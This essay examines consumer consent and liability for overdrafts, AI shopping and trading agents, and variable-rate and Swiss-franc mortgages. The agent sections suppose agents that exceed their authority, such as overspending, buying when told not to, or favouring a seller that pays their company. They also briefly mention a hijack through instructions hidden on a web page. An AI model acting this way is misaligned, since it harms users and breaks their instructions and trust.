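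The Association also argues that without overdrafts, many customers would turn to pawnshops or payday lenders. Willis cites transaction records which suggest that most people who overdrew had cheaper money available that day, in another account or on a credit card. But Low and colleagues found that frequent overdrafters were less likely to have a credit card, and those who had one had less credit left on it. Overdrafts are probably a reasonable choice for some of them in an emergency, which is a good reason to prefer a default or a cap on fees to a ban on overdrafts.

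### What protection costs careful customers

Careful customers who could pay the $5,000 bill would lose far less from the $500 cap than from a regulator banning the good plan, which would cost them an average of $17.50 a month. If the company charged 50% more than the cap's expected cost of $2.25, the cap would leave these customers about $1.13 a month worse off.

Part of what careful customers could lose under a limit is a subsidy from people who misjudge the risk. Banks opposed the overdraft rule partly by arguing that overdraft fees paid for free accounts. In 2006, 75% of account holders at the banks studied never overdrew, while the 14% who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90% of the fees. These frequent overdrafters were disproportionately poor. A careful customer who has to pay for her own account because of a limit loses money, but she has a weaker complaint than someone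 who has to buy insurance she doesn't want.

### What a waiver should show

A customer who waives a protection should know what she is giving up. The overdraft opt-in often didn't meet even a minimal version of this standard. In the 2012 survey, over half of the people who had paid a fee on a card purchase or cash withdrawal did not believe they had opted in.

Making waivers a nuisance is a poor solution. Willis points out that a long wait on hold could deter busy people who ought to opt out of the default. When Illinois required counselling before some mortgages, those loans became less common because of the hassle, not because borrowers understood them better. Asking for consent before every transaction can train people to click yes without reading.

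A trial period can help with overdrafts, because a customer soon finds out whether she can live with a declined card. She would learn much less about the $5,000 bill, which probably wouldn't come during the trial.

Testing her understanding directly seems more promising. Before the company removed the cap, the customer would have to state in dollars the most she could lose and how she would pay it. Someone with no financial interest in the answer should run the test, since a company could easily coach her. The waiver should take effect only after a few days and expire after a year. The company should be allowed to ask for the waiver only once, and any reward it offers should not exceed what the cap actually costs.

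If the loss has no ceiling, a customer can't correctly state the most she could lose, so she could show that she understood a waiver that raised her cap from $500 to $5,000, but not one that removed it. Even a perfect score on a test of understanding doesn't protect the people who would have to cover her losses. A customer with $2,000 in savings might fully understand a $5,000 cap and still be unable to pay, so there is a good case for letting customers raise the cap only as far as they could afford.

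## The case for making providers responsible

Caps and understanding tests protect a customer by changing what she can agree to. Another way to protect her is to make the provider responsible when something goes wrong. The argument is that the company that designs, sells or hosts an agent should owe duties to its users or bear some of their losses, because it can foresee and prevent many of those losses more cheaply than they can.

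### Who can prevent a loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave this argument its best-known form in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. He thought accident law should minimize the cost of accidents plus the cost of preventing them. One way is to charge the loss to the *least-cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents.

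Suppose a shopping agent has a million users, and its mistakes cost each of them an average of $10 a year. The provider could prevent 80% of these losses by spending $2 million a year on better checks, or $2 per user. A user could prevent the same share of her own losses by spending two hours a year reviewing orders. If users bear the losses, the provider gains from better checks only if users notice the improvement and reward it. If the provider bears the losses, it can save $8 million by spending $2 million.

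The provider also learns about rare mistakes much sooner than any one user, just as the electricity company could learn the odds of the $5,000 bill before its customers did. A user who has never seen such a mistake has little basis for deciding how hard to try to avoid it.

Sometimes the least-cost avoider is someone other than the provider. A user who gives the wrong delivery address could easily have avoided the loss, and a grocer could query an order for 500 apples from a household that normally buys five. There may also be more than one provider. In Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, the lawyer David Tilbury lists four parties who might share liability with the consumer or bear it instead of her: the merchant, the payment company, the developer of the AI model, and the business that deploys it. A user can't easily tell whether the model or the app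 around it caused a mistake. It would be simplest for her if the business she dealt with had to compensate her and then recovered the money from the developer if the model was at fault.

### How much of agency law fits software

Agency law already has rules for agents who exceed their authority. *Actual authority* covers what the principal told the agent to do. It includes *implied authority*, which covers whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require. *Apparent authority* depends on what outsiders believe. If the principal's words or conduct lead a merchant to reasonably believe that the agent may make a deal on the principal's behalf, that deal can bind the principal even if she had privately told the agent not to make it.

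In the courier example, the agent had $100 to spend and spent $150. If the principal had led the courier company to think the agent could spend that much, she would owe the full $150. But Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent who overspends without authority has to pay the $50 difference, so the courier company gets its money and the principal pays only the $100 she agreed to.

The second half of this arrangement fails when the agent is software. The merchant may still be able to hold the principal to the deal, but the program has no money to repay her. Unless the provider pays, she bears a loss that the law would have put on a human agent. Human agents sometimes have no money either, but the threat of a claim at least gives them a reason to be careful.

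Apparent authority carries over to software fairly easily, because it depends on the principal's conduct and the merchant's beliefs. Implied authority needs some adjustment. A court can ask how a reasonable person would have understood the same instructions, since it can't sensibly ask what a program reasonably understood.

An agent also owes its principal a *duty of loyalty*, which means acting for her benefit and not its own. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it for $425 and $450 but buys the more expensive one, because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty. Human agents with a conflict of interest can usually proceed only if they disclose it and the principal agrees. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the Consumer Bankers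 Association's report on a symposium it held, describes a debate over whether such rules apply to nonhuman agents. It makes more sense to impose the duty on the company than on the program, because the company benefits from the deal with the seller.

Courts may also attribute an agent's actions to the people behind it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing". Mike Masnick (2026), of the blog Techdirt, notes that the hard part is working out which person. An agent's overspending raises a similar question, because the user gave the instructions and the provider built the program.

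### Who pays under American payment law

For most purchases, the user's position depends on how the agent pays. *Regulation E* covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit-card payments. It defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports such a transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. Reporting it within 60 days limits the loss to $500, and after that there may be no limit.

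But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave her card or login to. If that person exceeds her instructions, the consumer is liable until she tells the bank that that person may no longer make transfers.

Suppose a woman gives an agent her debit-card details and tells it to spend up to $50 on shoes, but it spends $900. If a thief had stolen the card and spent the $900, she would have lost at most $50, as long as she reported the theft promptly. If the exclusion applies to the agent, she could lose all $900. Telling the agent to stop wouldn't protect her from further transfers unless she also told the bank.

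Lawyers disagree about whether the exclusion applies. The American law firm Goodwin, in its alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, treats it as largely settled that a user who hands her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, consider it unresolved whether giving an agent access counts as authorization under Regulation E.

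The wording favours Goodwin in the ordinary case, because the company that runs the program is a "person" even if the program isn't, and the user gave that company her details. The outcome is less clear if a fraudster hijacks the agent with instructions hidden on a web page. The regulation's official commentary protects a consumer if a thief obtained her card or login by fraud, but a hijacker may not need to obtain either. The bank must prove authorization, which helps the user when the facts are uncertain.

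*Regulation Z* generally limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. It had no actual authority to buy, but a court could well find apparent authority because the shop saw a valid login and a working payment method, both of which the user had supplied.

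The cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin points out that if she wins, the merchant bears the loss in practice. This protects her, but the merchant may have filled the order correctly, and the company that built the agent pays nothing. Large merchants can shift the risk to that company by contract, but smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

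| How the agent pays | What the user's liability depends on | Who probably bears the loss if the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or ordinary electronic transfer | Whether she gave the agent her card or login | The user, though some lawyers consider this unsettled |
| Credit card | Whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The user, or the merchant if she successfully disputes the goods |
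| Wire transfer | Whether the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith | The user, if the bank followed it |
| Cryptocurrency | Mostly the terms of the service, since Regulation E's protections don't extend to crypto payment systems | The user |

An agent looking for the lowest fee might choose the payment method with the weakest protection. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that such savings could hurt consumers in the long run. Its members earn fees from card payments, so they have an interest in discouraging alternatives, but the concern seems reasonable. A user who asks for the cheapest deal has probably not considered that she might have less protection if the agent makes a mistake.

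### Mistakes, defects and lost money

Undoing the purchase itself can also be difficult. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Act's rule for correcting errors mainly helps individuals who make the error themselves while dealing with someone else's program. If a shopper types 100 instead of 10 on a website that gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel, provided she reports the error promptly, returns what she received and hasn't benefited from it. The rule probably doesn't help a user whose own agent ordered 100.

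The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if nobody can prove negligence. It covers only injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. According to its preamble, purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself. If a defective agent destroyed a user's family photos, she might have a claim for the cost of recovering them, but if it lost $5,000 of her savings on trades, she would need some other legal basis.

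American law also imposes strict liability for some defective products, but participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many users would bring small claims against providers. Few people will go to court over a $30 shirt when a lawsuit can cost more than they lost, and many online companies require arbitration and forbid class actions. A user who did sue would rely mostly on the common law and might win. The court would look at the user's instructions, the agent's interpretation of them and the surviving records.

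### Duties for brokers and AI companies

Trading raises the same problem with larger sums. In a letter dated June 23, seven House Democrats asked the SEC how it would regulate AI agents that trade for retail customers (Office of Representative Bill Foster, 2026). Brokers had begun letting customers connect outside agents to their accounts, while telling them that the broker did not control, supervise or audit those agents.

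In the letter's 13 questions, the representatives ask whether the SEC has required or recommended guardrails such as trade approvals, transaction logs, a dispute process, and limits on funding, positions and order sizes. They also ask whether a customer's choice of a third-party agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker of its existing duties. Brokers must already screen customers who want to trade options, for example, and it would be odd if connecting an agent removed that duty. Other questions cover when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether it would have to act in the user's best interest. The representatives requested written answers by July 31.

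A broker is a plausible least-cost avoider for some losses even if it knows nothing about the agent. It can reject an order that exceeds a customer's limit whether it comes from a person, a good program or a bad one. It is much less able to judge whether an agent had a sound reason to buy a share. The argument therefore supports making brokers responsible for enforcing limits more than it supports making them responsible for every bad investment.

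Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed duties for providers of AI agents. His AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would let users of large online platforms appoint AI agents to act for them there. The June discussion draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) would bar an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing her reasonably foreseeable harm, or going against her directions or reasonable expectations. The agent would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records. The provider would have to take reasonable measures to ensure all this, and users could not waive the duties through any form of consent.

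These rules fit very well when a shopping agent takes secret commissions, but they are harder to apply to risky choices. Suppose a wealthy user understands the good version of the $20 plan and tells her agent to join it. A $5,000 bill is unlikely but foreseeable. The agent might breach its duty to avoid foreseeable harm by following her directions, and she could not waive that duty. Congress could fix this by distinguishing risks that the user knowingly chose from risks that the agent added.

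The draft would also hold a provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents. This standard suits frequent small mistakes better than a single ruinous one, although one large loss might still show that the provider's precautions were unreasonable.

Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the introduced version doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duties, and under the June draft it would count every affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. This would give providers a strong reason to be careful, but a user who lost money might still have trouble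 getting it back.

### What American Express promised

Companies can also accept responsibility without a new law. In April 2026, American Express announced that it would "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges resulting from an AI agent's error. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limit this protection to agents registered with the company, and only if the agent sends it a record of the purchase that the customer authenticated.

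An error can be any purchase that deviates from that record, such as brown shoes when the customer asked for black. The customer must first try to return the item if the merchant allows it. The cover then includes the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. American Express may refuse a claim if the request was subjective, such as one for the "best" product or for really nice shoes.

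This is a sensible way to cover shopping mistakes, but it would do little about tail risk. If an agent signed a customer up for exactly the electricity plan she requested, a $5,000 bill two years later would not be a deviation from her request. American Express also reserved the right to change the terms or suspend purchases by agents at any time.

The company has since connected its cards to an AI shopping service. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's payment feature became the first to use American Express's agent system in November and reached more subscribers in December. Users check the final cart and confirm every purchase, and the card's usual protections apply. The article does not mention the cover for agent errors. That cover may matter less if users approve every cart, because a user who misses a mistake has arguably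 authorized it.

### Higher prices and careless users

Providers would pass at least some of their new costs on to users. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties in Warner's bill to strain businesses that rely on targeted advertising and to push some of them towards subscriptions. A user who now gets an agent for free might have to pay for one.

But when users bear the losses, they already pay for mistakes, an average of $10 each in the example with a million users. If the provider became liable, it would spend $2 per user on checks and $2 on the mistakes that remained. If handling claims cost another $3, the provider could break even by charging each user $7 more, and the average user would be $3 better off. A careful user who would have lost only $1 a year would be $6 worse off because she would be subsidizing other users. The average user would also be worse off if careless or dishonest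 claims added more than $3 per user.

Such claims are a real danger. Goodwin warns merchants about buyers who dislike what an agent chose and present their regret as a failure of delivery. Users could also stop checking expensive orders because someone else will pay. They would have a reason to take care if they had to pay the first $25 of each mistake, return the goods and report the problem quickly. Regulation E already does something similar by raising a consumer's maximum loss from $50 to $500 for late reporting.

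Electronic payments give some reason for optimism about making providers responsible. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 law behind Regulation E with giving consumers the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Card networks later went beyond the law and removed cardholders' liability for unauthorized transactions, which merchants' fees help pay for. The Association's members would benefit if technology companies shared the cost of agents' mistakes, but its praise for the 1978 law is somewhat credible because the law put costs on banks. Still, banks had decades to learn how often thieves steal cards, and providers have much less experience with how often agents make expensive mistakes.

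### Companies that withdraw

Some companies might leave the market rather than accept liability. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card numbers customers have given them. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Stripe, a payments company, uses one-time virtual cards to get agents' purchases through, but merchants complain that these cards cost more to accept.

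JPMorgan's decision shows that a company may restrict agents even without a new liability law. Clearer rules might bring some companies back if uncertainty was their main worry, but unlimited liability could drive others away. If an agent's mistakes cost more than the service is worth, and nobody can prevent them cheaply, users are better off without it. But a strict rule could also push out useful agents from small companies that can't afford the insurance, leaving the market to a few large providers.

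### Telling a mistake from a bad result

Even a provider willing to pay for its agent's mistakes needs some way to identify them. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that matches all of the user's criteria but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The agent followed her instructions, but a sensible person would probably have seen the problem. In a less clear example from Davis Wright Tremaine, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs much more than she expected. If she never mentioned a price, the agent may have done a reasonable job.

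Records help only if they connect the agent's decision to the user's instruction. In the shirt example, the shop can prove that an order came from the user's account, the AI company can prove that she said not to buy, and the payment company can prove that it charged her. Luitel points out that all three records can be accurate without settling whether she authorized this purchase. Technical standards could link the records, but someone would still have to decide who pays. There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the provider, as Regulation E does with banks, because the provider decides what its system records and can see more of what the agent did.

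Investments need a different rule from shopping because a loss often isn't evidence of a mistake. Suppose an agent invests $1,000 with an equal chance of gaining or losing $400. If the provider had to repay every loss, the user would gain an average of $200 at the provider's expense. If the possible gain and loss were $800 each, she would gain an average of $400, so the rule would reward her for choosing more risk.

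A better rule would judge the agent by what it was permitted to do and what it could have known when it traded. If a user allowed only broad share funds and the agent sold options, the provider should compensate her for any resulting loss, even if the trade looked good at the time. If she asked the agent to "invest sensibly" and lost 20% in a month when the market fell, that loss alone would be little evidence that the agent was at fault. A regulator could learn more by comparing thousands of accounts that use the same agent, although a market crash could cause losses in all of them at once and make a sound strategy look faulty.

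As with the capped electricity bills, many losses at once could be more than the provider can pay. A faulty update that cost a million users $500 each would leave the provider owing $500 million. Making providers responsible for large losses therefore works only if they have enough capital or insurance, or if something limits how much each agent can lose.

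## Whether borrowers understand variable-rate mortgages

The argument for free choice assumes that when people sign, they know roughly how much they could lose. Variable-rate mortgages are a good test of this because the lender can usually work out the worst case on the day of signing, and the sums are large enough for borrowers to care. The evidence is only about ignorance of the contract, since no agent has discretion over the rate.

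### How the payment can change

The interest rate on a variable-rate mortgage, called an adjustable-rate mortgage in the United States, is a market rate (the *index*) plus a fixed amount (the *margin*). If the index is 0.75% and the margin is 2.25%, the borrower pays 3%. Many of these loans have a fixed rate for the first few years. An *adjustment cap* limits how much the rate can change at each adjustment, and a *lifetime cap* limits how far it can ever rise above the starting rate.

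Suppose a woman borrows $200,000 over 30 years at 3%, with the rate fixed for the first five years. She pays about $843 a month, and after five years she owes about $177,800. If the rate then rises to 8%, her monthly payment increases by 63%, to about $1,372. If she takes home $3,500 a month, the mortgage goes from 24% of her take-home pay to 39%.

An adjustment cap of two points a year would spread the increase over three years, with payments of about $1,039, $1,250 and $1,359. With a lifetime cap of five points, the rate could never go above 8%, so the lender could tell the borrower the highest possible payment before she signed.

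Some loans keep the payment steady when the rate rises. At 8%, one month's interest on $177,800 is about $1,185. If she keeps paying $843, the lender adds the unpaid $342 to her debt. This *negative amortization* postpones the higher payment and makes it larger, and in the meantime she can't see the increase coming from her monthly bill.

### What borrowers knew about their own loans

In *Do borrowers know their mortgage terms?* (2008), Federal Reserve economists Bucks and Pence compared what American borrowers believed about their loans with what lenders reported. Their working paper, *Do Homeowners Know Their House Values and Mortgage Terms?* (2006), gives the details. The borrowers came from a 2001 survey of 4,442 households, 238 of which had adjustable-rate mortgages. The lenders' figures came mainly from a separate survey of different loans, so the comparison can show that borrowers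 as a group were wrong, but not which borrowers were.

Over 96% of borrowers could say what type of mortgage they had, how long it ran and roughly what they paid. The median annual payment they reported was $8,400, close to the $8,520 lenders reported. Borrowers with adjustable rates knew much less about how their payments could change. Among them, 35% did not know their adjustment cap, 41% did not know the highest rate the lender could charge, and 28% did not know which index their loan followed.

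Borrowers who gave an answer tended to underestimate how much their rates could rise. Borrowers most often reported an adjustment cap of one point, while lenders most often reported two. In the example, a borrower who thought the cap was one point would expect to pay at most $939 after the first change, but she might owe $1,039. Borrowers' and lenders' reports differed more on extreme outcomes. In the lenders' data, a quarter of the loans had no lifetime cap or allowed the rate to rise by more than 12 points, but only 2% of borrowers described their loans that way. A 12-point rise would increase the $843 payment to about $2,277.

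Bucks and Pence claim only that borrowers did not know their caps on the day of the survey, so the borrowers may have understood them at signing and later forgotten. If so, people with newer loans should have done better. *Why Don't ARM Borrowers Understand their Interest Rates?*, the slides for a talk by Pence, reports that 39% of people whose loans were less than two years old did not know their adjustment cap, compared with 30% of people with older loans. The groups are small, so the difference could be chance, but it does not support the idea that people forgot.

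A better defence of the borrowers is that the caps weren't worth learning, because not knowing them was a fairly cheap mistake for most people. Bucks and Pence simulated the index rising two percentage points a year for two years. In the lenders' data, 68% of borrowers would have seen their payments change by less than 5% of their gross income, and only 9% by more than 10%. About 11% would have been surprised by a change of more than 5% of income.

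The published study found that borrowers who faced large payment changes were less likely to know their terms, though they should have known them best if that were the reason. Among those earning less than $50,000, 40% did not know their adjustment cap, compared with 13% of those earning over $150,000. Pence attributes most of this ignorance to poor financial literacy and short time horizons. People who could not have borrowed $3,000 from family or friends in an emergency were less likely to know the cap, and someone that short of money may care mainly about this month's payment. Pence thinks disclosure can help with poor financial literacy but not with short time horizons.

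### Whether a better form helps

The strongest evidence for better disclosure comes from an experiment at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, tested 819 recent mortgage customers in 12 places on the paperwork for two imaginary loans. Half saw the forms then in use, and half saw a redesigned three-page form with all the main costs on the first page. Customers answered 61% of the questions correctly with the existing forms and 80% with the new one. The table gives the share who got each item wrong.

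| Item | Existing forms | Redesigned form |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Penalty for refinancing after two years | 68% | 44% |
| Loan amount | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| Interest rate | 32% | 20% |
| Large final payment | 30% | 30% |

These big improvements are evidence that mortgage disclosure can be fixed, but the last row is discouraging for tail risk. Some loans require the borrower to pay off most of the debt in one payment at the end. A sample of the new form highlighted this final payment, $190,568, on the first page, but just as many people missed it as with the old form. Perhaps they saw the number and mistook it for something else, since few people expect to owe so much at once.

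The experiment was also easier than taking out a real mortgage. People sat in a quiet room with the form in front of them, and most questions asked them to find a fact on it. They didn't have to decide whether they could afford the loan, and nobody hurried them to sign. All the loans had fixed rates, and Lacko and Pappalardo expected adjustable-rate loans to cause more confusion.

They also interviewed 36 people who had taken out a mortgage in the previous four months. Most were happy with it when the interview began, but many became less happy as they went through their paperwork. Some seem to have learned only then that their loan cost much more than they thought or carried a penalty for early repayment. Borrowers' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that they understand their loans. In the experiment, people with good credit scored 62% on the existing forms and people with poor credit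 scored 60%, so the confusion wasn't confined to risky borrowers.

### When rates rose after 2021

Much of this evidence is about twenty years old. Central banks raised interest rates sharply from 2022, and borrowers in Germany coped well. *The Response of Debtors to Rate Changes* (Fuster, Gianinazzi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,958 mortgage customers of a large German bank in late 2024. In the survey, 83% of customers knew that rates were higher than three years before, and the median guess at the current rate was 3.5%, which was about right. Only 18% of those with a substantial debt still to refinance said they weren't preparing for the change.

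Because borrowers had prepared, their payments rose by an average of €276 a year when their fixed period ended. The average rise would have been €1,044 if they had accepted the bank's standard offer. Many borrowers had rushed in 2022 to buy a *forward mortgage*, which fixes the rate on the next loan up to several years ahead.

German loans are an easier test than American adjustable-rate ones, because the rate stays fixed for 5 to 15 years and the borrower knows when it will change. She has time to act, so she keeps much of the power to withdraw, which meaningful consent requires. The survey also asked about market rates after they had risen, so the answers are weak evidence of what people expected when they signed. Only about 4% of the customers the bank invited completed it, and they were better educated than German borrowers in general.

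The bank also sent a letter about higher rates to over 35,000 borrowers. About a third remembered reading it, mostly people with larger loans, higher incomes and accurate beliefs about rates, so it mostly failed to reach those who knew least. The letter prompted some borrowers near the end of their fixed period to meet an adviser or refinance.

Canadian mortgages are a harder test of whether borrowers understand variable rates. Borrowers there moved into variable-rate loans in 2021, when these were much cheaper than fixed-rate ones (Bank of Canada, 2022). About three-quarters of variable-rate loans in Canada have a fixed monthly payment. If rates rise to the *trigger rate*, that payment covers only the interest. For the $200,000 loan after five years, the trigger rate would be about 5.7%. By the end of October 2022, up to half of these Canadian loans had passed their trigger rate. Some lenders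 then raised the payment, while others let the debt grow.

Contracts stated the trigger rate, but borrowers need to understand how a mortgage is paid down to make sense of that rate. In Ipsos (2019) focus groups, most Canadians could tell a fixed rate from a variable one but were confused about amortization, the gradual repayment of the debt. *When it comes to mortgages*, in Maclean's, reports a government survey in which three in ten people who had a mortgage or planned to get one did not know what "amortization period" meant. Neither source measures how many people knew their own trigger rate, but it would be surprising if most did.

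The first payment increases were often small. The Bank of Canada estimated that the median loan past its trigger rate needed a payment at most 5% higher, though a 30-year loan that started at 1.5% needed about 20% more. Borrowers whose payments moved with the rate faced larger increases. By 2023 they were paying 49% more on average than in February 2022, according to later Bank of Canada figures. They found out immediately, while many people with fixed payments learned of the problem only when the lender contacted them or the loan came up for renewal.

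### Option-payment loans and the rules that followed

Before 2008, many American lenders sold *option-payment* loans, which let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. The smallest choice often didn't cover the interest. Suppose a borrower takes out $200,000 at 7% but pays only $643 a month, the payment on a 1% loan. The first month's interest is $1,167, so her debt grows by over $500. If she keeps paying that amount, she owes about $230,000 after 50 months. Contracts typically required full payments once the debt reached a set limit, such as 115% of the original loan, and her payment would then jump to about $1,600. Many loans raised the minimum a little each year, which made the jump smaller.

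This payment is two and a half times the old one even if market rates never move. For a borrower who always paid the minimum, the increase wasn't a tail risk, because the lender could predict it almost to the month. It may still have shocked her, since her statements for the first four years showed a payment she could easily afford.

Congress responded in 2010 by requiring lenders to check that borrowers can repay. Under the *ability-to-repay* rule, which took effect in January 2014, a lender must look at the borrower's income, debts and credit history and reasonably conclude that she can afford the loan. If the loan allows negative amortization, the lender must check whether she could afford the payments needed to repay the largest balance the loan could reach. Lenders also get strong legal protection for *qualified mortgages*, which can't include negative amortization, so they have little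 reason to offer it.

The rule protects people who never read the paperwork, but it offers limited protection against a rise in rates. The general test uses the current index plus the margin, or the introductory rate if that is higher. For a qualified mortgage, the lender uses the highest rate possible in the first five years. If the woman's 3% rate can't change within that period, her loan could pass either test on a payment of $843, and the lender would not have to check whether she could pay $1,359.

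Disclosure of the worst case has improved more. Since October 2015, lenders have had to show on the first page of a standard form how high the monthly payment of principal and interest can go, and in which year. With a two-point adjustment cap and a five-point lifetime cap, the form for her loan would show a maximum payment of $1,359, in year 8. Lacko and Pappalardo had suggested putting the maximum payment on the first page of their form for adjustable loans. Judging by the answers to their final-payment question, some borrowers will still miss it, but the maximum payment is the right number to show them. It leaves out only how likely that payment is, which no lender knows.

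### Swiss-franc loans and the average consumer

Many mortgage borrowers in central and eastern Europe took a different risk by borrowing Swiss francs while earning Romanian lei, Hungarian forints or Polish zlotys. These loans generally had a lower interest rate in return for the currency risk, according to an EU legal adviser in Agence Europe's *Advocate General clarifies circumstances in which foreign currency loan reimbursement clause*. Juhász and Kriston write of hundreds of thousands of victims of foreign-currency loans in *Foreign Exchange Loan Contracts*.

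Suppose a borrower who earns lei owes 100,000 francs when a franc costs 2 lei, so her debt is 200,000 lei. If the franc rises to 4 lei, she owes 400,000 lei and her monthly payment in lei doubles, but her salary and her house may be worth no more than before. A cap on her interest rate would not help, because the exchange rate has no ceiling. Unlike the woman with the 8% cap, she can't know her worst-case loss in lei.

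Ruxandra Andriciuc and 68 others borrowed francs from a Romanian bank in 2007 and 2008 and later asked the courts to cancel the term requiring them to repay in francs. Under EU law, judges can't normally review the central terms of a consumer contract for fairness if the company wrote them in plain, intelligible language. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Andriciuc and Others* (2017) that the duty to repay in francs was a central term. But the court held that the term was plain and intelligible only if an average consumer, reasonably well informed and careful, could see that the exchange rate might move and "assess the potentially significant economic consequences" for her payments.

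If a bank fails this test, the national court must still decide whether the term is unfair, meaning that it created a significant imbalance, contrary to good faith. The court can ask whether a bank dealing fairly could reasonably have assumed that the consumer would accept the term in individual negotiations. It considers what the bank could have known when it made the loan, so a borrower can't win just because the franc later rose.

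As a test of meaningful consent, this is much stricter than asking whether the borrower had a chance to read the contract. A statement that "the borrower bears the exchange-rate risk" would probably fail, because it doesn't indicate the amounts involved. But the consumer in the test is imaginary, like the reasonable person in the North Carolina statute on medical consent, so a bank that explains a term clearly can hold a borrower to it even if she misunderstood it. The test also covers only the day of signing, not her ability to get out later. Once the franc has doubled, she can leave only by paying back twice as many lei.

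It is less clear how much the bank must tell her about extreme movements. Advocate General Wahl, who advised the Court on the case, thought banks had no duty to warn of changes they couldn't foresee, such as exceptional swings in exchange rates, according to the press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-186/16* (2017). That would let banks stay silent about the losses that matter most here. The Court of Justice pointed instead to a recommendation from Europe's financial-risk board that banks show how a severe fall in the local currency would affect payments. This seems the better approach, because a bank can easily calculate what would happen if the franc doubled, even if it can't predict that it will.

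In a later case, a Polish consumer who borrowed the equivalent of about €100,000 in 2019 complained that his bank had not explained WIBOR, the index his mortgage followed. According to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-471/24* (2026), the Court held that banks need not explain how the index is calculated. *WIBOR litigation*, in the law-firm publication In Principle, points out that banks must still give borrowers enough information to assess how a change in the rate would affect them. This distinction is sensible because, of the gaps in knowledge that Bucks and Pence found, not knowing the index matters much less than not knowing the highest possible rate.

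Going to court is a slow way to withdraw consent. *Limitation periods and restitution after loan invalidity* (2026) discusses three more Swiss-franc judgments, delivered in April 2026, about when, after a court cancels a loan, the bank loses the right to reclaim the money it lent. A borrower who wins can escape a very large loss, but by then she may have spent years making payments she could barely afford. A cap on how much the debt could grow in her own currency would have protected her from the start.

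### Borrowers who came out ahead

Many people had good reasons to choose a variable rate. If the fixed rate is 4% and the variable rate starts at 3%, a borrower who sells after five years saves about $6,700 in payments and owes about $3,100 less at the end. She doesn't need to know her lifetime cap, because she will sell before it matters. But plans to move don't explain much of the ignorance that Bucks and Pence found. Borrowers who expected to stay in their homes were, if anything, less likely to know their cap than those who expected to move.

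Some borrowers kept their adjustable-rate loans and gained when rates fell. Di Maggio, Kermani and colleagues (2017), in *Interest Rate Pass-Through*, studied American loans whose rates reset downwards, cutting payments by up to 50%. Some borrowers bought cars with the savings, and others paid off debt. A ban on adjustable rates would have denied them these savings during a deep recession, when many households badly needed the money.

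People can also be too afraid of variable rates. Botsch and Malmendier, in *The Long Shadows of the Great Inflation*, find that Americans who have lived through higher inflation expect larger rate rises and prefer fixed-rate loans, at a sizeable cost to some of them. The customer on the $20 plan makes the opposite mistake. A warning about the highest possible payment might help a young borrower who has only seen low rates but lead an older one to overpay even more for safety.

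The wave of defaults after 2006 is weaker evidence against variable rates than many people assume. A borrower who loses her job can usually sell the house and repay the loan, as long as the house is worth more than she owes. When American house prices fell by roughly a quarter, millions of people lost that option. Borrowers with fixed rates also defaulted in large numbers, and from 2008 many adjustable rates were falling. Option-payment loans did make things worse by increasing people's debts while their houses lost value. But many borrowers would have defaulted even if they had understood their rate caps perfectly.

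A good outcome isn't evidence that a borrower consented to the risk. A borrower who never learned the cap on her interest rate and then saw the rate fall was lucky. She had agreed to the same unknown risk as a neighbour whose rate rose.

### When the borrower relies on a broker

Some borrowers in Lacko and Pappalardo's interviews had relied mainly on a loan officer or mortgage broker to explain the terms instead of checking the documents. This is reasonable, since people use brokers largely to avoid having to become experts on mortgages. But disclosure to these borrowers has little effect unless the broker is both competent and loyal. The redesigned form warned borrowers not to rely on oral promises, which is good advice but hard to follow for someone who can't understand the written terms.

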